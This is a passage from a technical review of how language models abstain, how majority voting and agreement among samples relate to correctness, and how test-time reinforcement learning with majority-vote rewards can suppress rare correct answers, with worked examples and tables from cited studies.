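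The last row comes from a method called TruthRL, which trains a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It outperformed the best filter by answering better, but was no better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to be accurate and left the abstaining to a separate filter, which used the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer was correct. When both methods answered the same number of questions, the error rate with the separate filter was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and developers could still change the threshold afterwards.

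They had much less control with TruthRL. In theory, awarding −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points for abstaining should produce models that answer when p is above 25%, 50% or 75%. Yet the share of questions the trained models answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. The penalty a developer sets may therefore have little effect on the threshold the model applies.

A calibrated filter can also be useless at a strict threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Their basic filter used 500 graded answers to rescale the model's rating of each answer into a probability that it was correct. At a threshold of 0.85, the filter released two of the 2,000 answers, both correct.

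Terven and colleagues trained a second filter on 8,000 graded answers and tested it on the same 2,000 answers. At the same threshold, it released 20.9% of them, about 370 correct answers and 47 wrong ones. The first filter had released no wrong answers, but it had withheld nearly all of those 370 correct ones. The second filter's error rate was 11.3%, still below the 15% that the threshold allows. The first filter's scores rarely rose above 85% because they separated right answers from wrong ones less well, and a calibrated probability based on a weak signal stays close to the average accuracy. Estimating p better can thus recover many of the correct answers that a strict threshold withholds, without lowering the threshold.

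Some correct answers are lost because of how answers are graded. Terven and colleagues used a program that counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed answer, apart from small differences of format. An annotator reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the program had marked as errors were correct. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of cases, so it doesn't give an overall rate of grading errors. But a filter trained on such grades may learn to hold back correct answers in unexpected wording.

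### Models trained to abstain

Training a model to hold back can remove far more correct answers than filtering its answers does. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, wrote 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft* and gave each model five passages from an older copy of the game's wiki. The answers to 300 of them concerned features added later, so the right response was to admit not knowing. The other 700 questions had answers in the old wiki.

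Two Trust-Align models, trained to abstain, recognised about 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% and 57% for the models they were built from. But accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger one, because they declined more than half of those questions. The questions the smaller model declined were only slightly harder than average, since the model it was built from answered 43% of them correctly, compared with 49% of all the answerable questions.

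The comparison disadvantages Trust-Align, which was trained to answer only from the passages supplied, because the benchmark also accepts answers from memory. Instructions can cause the same problem without such training. Thakur and colleagues told six other models to answer only from a single retrieved passage, and the models declined between 33% and 78% of the answerable questions, depending on the model and its settings. When allowed to use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19%.

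A third model did better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reported that the model's training improved abstention while preserving performance on answerable questions. In Thakur and colleagues' test, the model scored 44.9%, against 49.1% for the model it was built from, a small loss compared with Trust-Align's. Its training hadn't included retrieved passages, so the test was also outside its usual conditions.

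Models without special training also withhold plain truths. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which creature would make an attacking cave spider run away. The top passage it received included the fact that cave spiders are afraid of armadillos, but the model replied that the context did not contain the answer. A single case can't show whether the oddity of the fact contributed to this reply.

### Longer texts

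A biography contains dozens of claims, so a system can leave some out without refusing to answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) described an early method for training models to do this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a model write several versions of a text, scored each for truthfulness, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

They tried two kinds of score, one that checked each claim against Wikipedia and one that relied on the model's own confidence. For the confidence score, a program turned each claim into a question, such as when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and a model answered it 20 times. If 70% of the answers were 1955 and 30% were 1953, the claim scored 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right if the model is calibrated. The text's score was the average of its claims' scores.

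Because the score is an average, a claim can lower it even when the claim is probably true. If nine claims each have a confidence of 0.9, adding a tenth with a confidence of 0.8 lowers the average to 0.89, so training favours the version without it. In effect, the threshold for each claim is the average confidence of the others, regardless of how much harm an error would do. The method also discourages whole topics. The birth year scores 0.58 whichever of the two years the text gives, so the safest biography leaves it out. The Wikipedia score has no such bias against low-confidence facts, provided that Wikipedia supports them.

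Training on the Wikipedia-based score also brought by far the largest improvement, with the model's own confidence second. The tuned model's error rate was 53% lower on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-Chat, a chatbot of the same size. On the medical questions, tuning also increased the number of correct claims per answer, but that total doesn't show whether the model replaced unusual facts with familiar ones.

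In conformal methods, a developer runs a filter on graded examples and chooses a cutoff that keeps the error rate below a set limit. The limit then holds for new cases as long as they resemble the graded ones. Terven and colleagues point out that, for single answers, the limit applies to the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. A system that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong would meet a limit of 10%, even though half its answers are false. Conformal factuality applies the same idea to longer texts by deleting the least certain claims first. The guarantee covers only errors, so a text with every claim deleted would satisfy it. How many true claims remain depends on the certainty score, and if that score mostly measures familiarity, the filter will delete unfamiliar true claims first.

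### Who loses the correct answers

Researchers call a system that can decline to answer a selective classifier, particularly when it sorts cases into categories. Its average accuracy can rise while it gets worse for some of the people who use it. Imagine a medical chatbot that receives 800 questions about common diseases and 200 about rare ones. For the rare diseases, its confidence is misleading, because it is surest when it mistakes them for something common. A filter then removes the following answers:

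| | Common diseases | Rare diseases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 640 of 800 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |
| Withheld: correct | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Withheld: wrong | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Correct after filtering | 560 of 600 (93%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 620 of 720 (86%) |

Overall accuracy improves by 10 points, but patients with rare diseases lose half of their correct answers, and their remaining answers are less reliable than before. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 43, but a developer who looked only at the last column would miss this and conclude that the filter worked.

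Terven and colleagues' results contain a milder case, with sets of questions in place of groups of people. They adjusted their basic filter on TriviaQA and then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open. Averaged over two thresholds, the adjustment reduced the error rate among released answers from 35.7% to 23.0% on TriviaQA, but only from 70.4% to 63.6% on NQ-Open, so the gap between the two sets widened from about 35 points to 41. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 63.2% of those on NQ-Open were. The filter was adjusted to how often answers with a given score were correct on TriviaQA, and answers with the same score were correct much less often on NQ-Open.

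## When is agreement among samples a sign of truth?

In the comparison of filters above, disagreement among a model's samples picked out wrong answers far better than low token probability did. A question usually has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, so most samples should agree if the model has learned the answer and scatter if it is guessing. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) quotes Tolstoy's line about happy families being alike and each unhappy family being unhappy in its own way. But samples can also agree on the same wrong answer, and then their agreement is misleading.

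### From samples to a score

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the simplest way to use agreement. A developer asks the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the responses to vary, and keeps the most frequent final answer. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, write this as

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

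where aᵢ is the answer in sample i, and the bracketed term is 1 if that answer matches a and 0 if it doesn't. The winner's share of the samples can then serve as its confidence.

Counting works for short answers, but longer ones can share a meaning without sharing any wording. Other methods therefore use an entailment model, a smaller program that estimates how far one statement follows from another on a scale from 0 to 1. As Xue and colleagues describe the procedure, the program compares every pair of samples and fills a table with the results. A score in the style of SelfCheckGPT, a well-known error detector, is 1 minus the average of that table. Semantic entropy turns each number into a yes or no, groups the samples that mean the same thing, and computes

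H = −Σₖ qₖ log₂ qₖ

where qₖ is the share of samples in group k. This is the average surprisal of a sample, measured by meaning instead of by wording.

Of the ten imagined answers about the capital of Australia, seven are Sydney and three are Canberra. The vote returns Sydney with a confidence of 0.7. Comparing each sample with all ten, including itself, gives 42 mismatches in 100 comparisons, so the SelfCheckGPT-style score is 0.42. Semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, where 0 would mean complete agreement and 3.3 bits would mean ten different answers. All three numbers would be the same if Canberra had won by seven to three, because they measure how much the samples agree and don't depend on which answer is true.

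### What a vote converges on

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share approaches the probability that the model gives it. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3. In one case a single wrong answer has 0.4, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. In the other case ten wrong answers have 0.07 each. The vote is then correct this often:

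| Samples | One wrong answer at 0.4 | Ten wrong answers at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | about 11% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | nearly 100% |

The correct answer has the same q in both columns. Whether it wins depends on whether the errors concentrate on one rival.

If agreement is a sign of truth because wrong samples rarely coincide, it should mean more where there are many ways to be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models on two benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so wrong samples coincide more easily. Agreement correlated with correctness on both, but more weakly on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME (0.31 to 0.59). The benchmarks also differ in subject, so the number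 of possible answers may not be the whole explanation.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was also the most consistent. On 77% of the GPQA cases, at least 80% of its samples agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed less, but it was about as accurate. Ding suggests that training such as RLHF may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. Part of the agreement on GPQA also came from the position of the options, since a model that tends to pick option B will pick it repeatedly regardless of its content.

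### Errors that repeat

TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, targets common misconceptions and myths. A question might ask whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Many web pages repeat such myths, so a model that learned from them may give the same wrong answer every time. Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, contains detailed clinical questions on which a weak model is more likely to guess.

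In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) examined this difference with 16 open models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They presented each question in several versions that should not affect the answer, for example with the options reordered. They counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. Accuracy was low on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, but many more of the errors on Med-HALT were unstable.

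Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how consistently they answer. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, but reordering the options changed Llama2's answer on about 60% of the questions and Llama3's on only 31%. In one question, about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline in every version, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The base model, Llama3-8B, made the same error in the original version but changed its answer in others. An agreement filter would probably catch the base model's error but miss the Instruct model's.

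Ganesh and colleagues then tested four error detectors, including one in the style of SelfCheckGPT. For each model, they averaged each detector's score over the correct answers and over the wrong ones, then checked whether the averages differed in the same direction across the 16 models. On the three main benchmarks, the difference between correct and wrong answers was statistically significant in six of twelve tests. When they compared stable answers with unstable ones instead, the difference was significant in eleven.

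They conclude that the detectors detect consistency, not correctness. That is somewhat too strong, since half of the tests did show a link with correctness. But none of the four tests on TruthfulQA did, and the errors there were mostly stable. The tests also compare averages, so they don't show how well a detector sorts individual answers. None of the models had more than 30 billion parameters.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, with the same meaning, in all of 15 random samples. For example, when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, one model kept answering aluminium, a mistake that also appears on blogs, instead of magnesium. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, while the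 number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but checking whether samples agree could catch a smaller share of them.

Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one 82% to 92% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is no better than guessing. That failure follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, because a method that relies on disagreement among samples can't detect errors on which the samples agree. The more important finding is that these errors persist in larger models.

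More recent and much stronger models make errors of this kind too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, most of them from professional exams, together with altered versions such as paraphrases and translations. They scored the consistency of each set of answers from 0 to 1 and used 0.8 as the cutoff:

| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
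|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistency is informative here, since an inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. Withholding the inconsistent answers would reduce the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60% of the errors were consistent and would pass the filter. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version.

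The filter would also withhold 2,378 answers, two thirds of which were correct. By the threshold rule from the previous section, withholding them is worthwhile only for a user who needs an answer to be more than 66% likely to be right. Many users of a financial assistant might want that much reliability.

### When voting makes the answer worse

A vote can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its chance of success on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this on all 198 GPQA Diamond problems, drawing at least 64 samples per problem from each of two small models. For every problem, the study compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample:

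| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where voting hurt | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |

The average rises because the gains are larger than the losses. If the correct answer has a 20% share and a wrong answer leads, voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If the correct answer leads with 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

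High agreement was only a weak sign that the leading answer was correct. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was correct 28.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random guessing and slightly less often than when its samples were more divided. These percentages come from only 59 problems for Qwen and 35 for Llama. Bahuguna also used agreement among a few early samples to decide when to take a full vote, but this was no more accurate than always voting.

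The percentages don't apply to larger models. Llama's single answers were barely better than chance, so a wrong answer was bound to be the most common one on most problems. Voting over many samples hurts only where that happens, and a model whose single answers are right 95% of the time can have at most one such problem in ten. Bahuguna tried to include three models trained for longer reasoning but could not evaluate them within a small budget. For a model of any size, though, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong wherever a wrong answer is the most probable one.

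### Correct answers that lose the vote

Voting discards a correct answer when at least one sample contains it but a different answer wins the vote. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with 16 samples per question. At least one sample was right on 87.19% of the questions, but the vote was right on 78.59%. Voting therefore discarded a correct answer on 8.6% of the questions, which is 40% of those it got wrong. It still did better than a single sample, which was right 74.69% of the time.

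Correct answers lose the vote more often on harder questions. For the original Qwen3-14B with 32 samples per question, the vote was right on 7.7% of a verified set of SimpleQA questions, while 24.6% had at least one correct sample. The vote therefore failed on more than two thirds of the questions that the model answered correctly at least once.

Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. An answer that a model gives only one time in ten has an 81% chance of turning up at least once in 16 samples. If a question has only two possible answers, tossing a coin 16 times will almost certainly produce the right one at least once. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what a better way of choosing among the samples could recover, not a measure of what the model has learned.

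Correct answers that lose the vote are also difficult to identify. Xi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is right. The probe was good at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. But when used to pick one of 32 samples on TriviaQA, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the vote. Among samples for the same question, it ranked a correct one above a wrong one only 65% of the time.

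Marina and colleagues also observe that correct answers are often present but outvoted, and they train a ranking program to find more of them. Another alternative, the "surprisingly popular" rule, favours answers that get more votes than people predicted. When developers use majority votes as training rewards, training can also make outvoted correct answers even rarer.

A plain vote acts as a surprise penalty when evidence other than the count shows that the minority answer is right. Suppose nine samples guess the same wrong date for a treaty and a tenth quotes the page that records the right one. If anyone can check the page, the tenth answer has a p close to 1, but its q is only 0.1, and the vote discards it because a quotation counts the same as a guess.

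### Agreement between different models

A second model can provide some of the independence that repeated sampling lacks, but how strongly its agreement supports an answer depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. If instead they were both wrong on 12% of the questions rather than 4%, and chose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an answer they agreed on would be right only 91% of the time. That is still better than either model alone, but the chance of error is more than four times as high as it would be if their errors were independent.

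In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a separate collection of 349 models, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

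Shared training text is one possible reason that models make the same errors, but not the only one. Many capable models will choose a tempting wrong option, just as many capable students do. If the answer key is wrong, all the models that give the true answer will appear to share an error.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. When Qwen2.5-7B made a self-consistent error, each of five other models repeated it in 5% to 29% of cases. Their measure is stricter than Kim and colleagues', because it includes questions that the other model got right and requires the other model to repeat the error consistently. The questions also had free-text answers, which leave more room for different mistakes. Still, the result suggests that comparing a model's answers with another model's would reveal many errors that sampling the first model repeatedly would not.

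Results from Xue and colleagues support this. They trained a neural network on the tables of pairwise comparisons to estimate the best possible performance of any method based on one model's samples. Existing methods were already close to that limit. Adding comparisons with a second model raised the limit, in some cases even when the second model was weaker. Adding a different source would therefore help more than taking more samples from one model or improving the formula.

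Choosing that source from another model family may not be enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. The share of false claims that both accept is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both models accept 30% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, they jointly accept 16.6%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 brings this down to 14.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 25% brings it down to 13.0%.

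Gorbett and colleagues measured the two values of ρ using the internal activity of 15 open models. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another way of reading the models' activity it was slightly higher. So a more accurate checker from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

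In the study of financial questions, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Some excess is expected because some questions are hard for both models. Whatever the cause, a user who trusted the models' agreement would accept many of these errors.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving every model an equal vote may also have lowered the majority's accuracy by letting several weaker models overrule the best one.

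Choosing among several models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, though that is only 17 problems. In a smaller test with 15 models and a mixture of subjects, the best model scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of the questions. None of the four programs tested for picking a model for each question closed more than a tenth of the gap between those two figures. Chen concludes that the gains from combining models come from using models that fail on different questions, not from adding more models.

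Developers need graded answers to measure whether a given panel has that property. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend testing a small graded sample from the intended field before relying on agreement, and reporting how many errors pass the filter. None of the three figures they propose reporting measures how many correct answers the filter withholds, although the same sample would provide that number.

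## What does reinforcement learning do to rare correct answers?

A majority vote discards a minority answer, but the model can still give that answer the next time someone asks. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making some answers more likely and others less likely. A correct answer that earns no reward may therefore eventually stop appearing in the model's samples. How often this happens depends mainly on where the rewards come from, but rare correct answers can become less likely even when every reward is accurate.

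### Rewards within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for training models to reason, and DeepSeek used it for its R1 model. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward in the group

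Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign. If all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

These rewards normally require an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which doesn't need one. The model answers each question 64 times, and the method treats the most frequent answer as correct. Answers that match it earn 1 and all others earn 0, and the model trains on 32 of the 64. The questions come from the test itself, but the model never sees the true answers.

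TTRL works surprisingly well in mathematics. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it did nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same problems. But the model's accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, measured an average relative gain of only 0.59% for TTRL over 17 benchmarks that combine images and text.

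### When the majority is wrong

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, give the example of a question that a model answers 32 times. Eighteen samples share a wrong answer, ten are correct, and four contain other errors. Under majority reward the average is 18/32, or about 0.56, and under true reward it is 10/32, or about 0.31. The advantages are therefore:

| Answer | Samples | Majority reward | True reward |
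|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wrong answer | 18 | +0.44 | −0.31 |
| Correct answer | 10 | −0.56 | +0.69 |
| Other wrong answers | 4 | −0.56 | −0.31 |

Majority reward gives the correct answer the same reward as the four stray errors. In a simplified model where each answer has one adjustable score and every update has a step size of 1, the correct answer's share falls from 31% to 24% after one update and to 9% after five. With true rewards, it has the largest share after two updates. Majority reward therefore builds a surprise penalty into training, since the correct answer loses share only because its q is 10/32.

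Zuo and colleagues explain why the method can still work when the vote is often wrong. A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the most common answer, even if that answer is also wrong. They call this a "lucky hit". In the example above, only the four stray errors get the right reward. If the most common wrong answer had five of the 32 samples, the correct answer had two and the other 25 were scattered errors, those 25 would get the right reward. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right, because the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the samples on average.

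The 92% figure doesn't show which samples get the wrong reward. When the vote is wrong, these are the samples with the leading wrong answer and all the correct samples. In the scattered case, the two correct samples still get a negative advantage.

Taking more samples doesn't correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that developers generally can't tell when the majority is wrong without outside information.

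### The extinction window

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how three models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B) did on individual problems from AIME 2025 and MATH-500 during TTRL. The models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably before training. They became less accurate on 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7% that had been out of reach. Most of the improvement came from more consistently solving problems the models could already solve.

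The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500 the results were:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Qwen3-4B was largely immune because the correct answer already led on most of its problems, so the votes reinforced the right answers.

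On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training. By the final third of training it almost never won, and problems that had degraded rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. A developer can see a sign that the window is closing without an answer key, because the winning answer stops changing between training steps.

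The Llama figures are hard to reconcile. Accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on the problems where the model got worse, which should have lowered its overall score by about 34 points, yet the score rose by 8. Both figures can be true only if they describe different stages of training or were measured differently. They are therefore better evidence that correct answers disappear than of how many do.

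Lin and colleagues tried to preserve minority answers by giving a small reward, while the winning answer was still changing, to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. The correct answer in the 32-sample example would qualify, since it had ten votes and needed eight. This reward raised average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% under plain TTRL to 27.6% for Llama, from 42.3% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5 and from 57.6% to 59.5% for Qwen3. Combined with two other changes that weaken or skip updates on risky problems, it reduced the share of degraded problems for Llama from 60.2% to 28.0%.

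The rule doesn't distinguish a correct runner-up from a wrong one, and it doesn't protect a correct answer with less than a quarter of the votes. It also depends on the model already being right fairly often. Lin and colleagues found the full method most useful where initial accuracy was between about 30% and 70%.

A more selective approach is to look for signs that a particular minority answer is right. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links samples that give the same answer, with stronger links when the reasoning is similar and the model is confident. A correct group of n samples can beat a larger wrong group of m if its links are more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times as strong. For ten correct samples against 18 wrong ones, that is 17/9, or about 1.9 times. Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, the method improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 percentage points, compared with 20.4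 for TTRL. The method fails when the model is more confident in its wrong answers, as the model may well be with a common myth.

Shen and colleagues instead used outside information by training a checking model on a limited set of problems with known answers. They gave extra weight to majority answers that were wrong and minority answers that were correct. During TTRL, the checker examined the most common answer and, if it rejected that, the second most common. This improved accuracy in all nine combinations of models and problem sets. For Qwen3-1.7B on AMC, an easier competition than AIME, the better of two checkers raised accuracy from 56.1% to 59.4%, which closed 38.5% of the gap to training on true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar correction in which software tools check the popular answer.

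### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading. A training step combines the updates from many questions and applies the sum to the whole model. With 64 to 128 questions per step, a question's own answers accounted for less than 1% of the change in how the models answered it. The rest came from the other questions, so a wrong vote on one question can do little harm by itself.

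Wrong labels affect the model more when the errors on different questions push it in the same direction. If 100 correct labels each push the model one step north and 100 wrong labels each push it one step in a random direction, the correct labels add up to 100 steps north, while the wrong ones mostly cancel and typically add up to about ten steps. If all the wrong labels push east instead, they add up to 100 steps, and the model moves north-east.

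Wilson and colleagues make this precise by measuring how large the sideways part of the update is compared with the update from true labels. As the number of questions per step grows, this ratio approaches

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong label, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the sideways error and the true update for one question. ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the true updates, respectively, agree in direction across questions. If the errors have no direction in common, ρ_e and the whole expression are zero, however many labels are wrong.

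They checked this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for chance differences between groups of questions, they found that the cosine between the majority-vote update and the true-label update was 1 for all five models, within the margin of error.

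Their label-flip test isolates the reason. Starting from true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they reversed some of them, either at random or by a shared rule that picked out the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The cosine with the true update was then:

| Rewards reversed | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

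The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random did not change the direction, but reversing the same share by one rule pointed the model away from the truth. Majority votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of this model's answers, and those errors were about as unrelated to each other as random errors.

Training on other questions can even correct a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems it hadn't trained on. Its majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as resampling alone would correct. Only 4.4% of the majorities that had been right became wrong. This also helps explain how TTRL can produce models whose single answers beat the original model's majority vote.

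True labels still worked better. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true-label rewards. Wilson and colleagues trained only this model, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The comparison of directions is therefore stronger evidence than the training runs.

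Their account also predicts that majority rewards should fail on errors that many questions share, such as those caused by common misconceptions. If a model tends to assume that a country's largest city is its capital, it will answer Sydney for Australia, Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey, and rewarding each of these answers strengthens the same wrong assumption. Wilson and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, so this remains a prediction for factual questions. But a surprising true answer is most likely to be outnumbered by confident wrong answers on factual questions.

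### How far the two results fit together

The two groups differed in how often they repeated questions. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 questions per step from a collection of about 29,000, so their 20 steps used roughly 5,000 and didn't need to repeat any. The original TTRL recipe goes over MATH-500 ten times, AMC 30 times and AIME 2024 80 times, and Lin and colleagues also trained repeatedly on fixed sets of test questions. An error that cancels against others in one step can build up if the same question returns with the same wrong label. Wilson and colleagues list repeated questions as a second case where they expect their result to fail. They found that errors accumulated slightly faster than they would by chance even over nine steps with new questions.

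Fewer errors also cancel out when the test set is small. In Wilson and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared signal began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions per step, while AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

The choice of models explains some of the remaining difference. Wilson and colleagues trained a base version of Qwen3-4B, and Lin and colleagues found almost no damage in Qwen3-4B either. The results conflict more for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was damaged most in Lin and colleagues' experiments even though its majority-vote update was initially in the right direction. An update can start in the right direction and go wrong later as the votes become more fixed, but Wilson and colleagues didn't track Llama through training.

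*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that derive rewards from a model's own answers. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, but training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when the majority answers were all wrong at the start. That seems to count against small, repeated test sets as the explanation. However, a model can avoid a general collapse and still lose correct answers to particular problems. Researchers could separate these effects by training the same model for the same number of steps on repeated and on new questions, and tracking each problem.

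### True rewards can neglect rare successes too

With an accurate answer key, a correct minority answer gets a positive advantage, but its probability may still increase only slightly. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied this in formal mathematics, where the program Lean checks every step of a proof. They trained a model with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Training improved the chance of finding a proof within 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the original.

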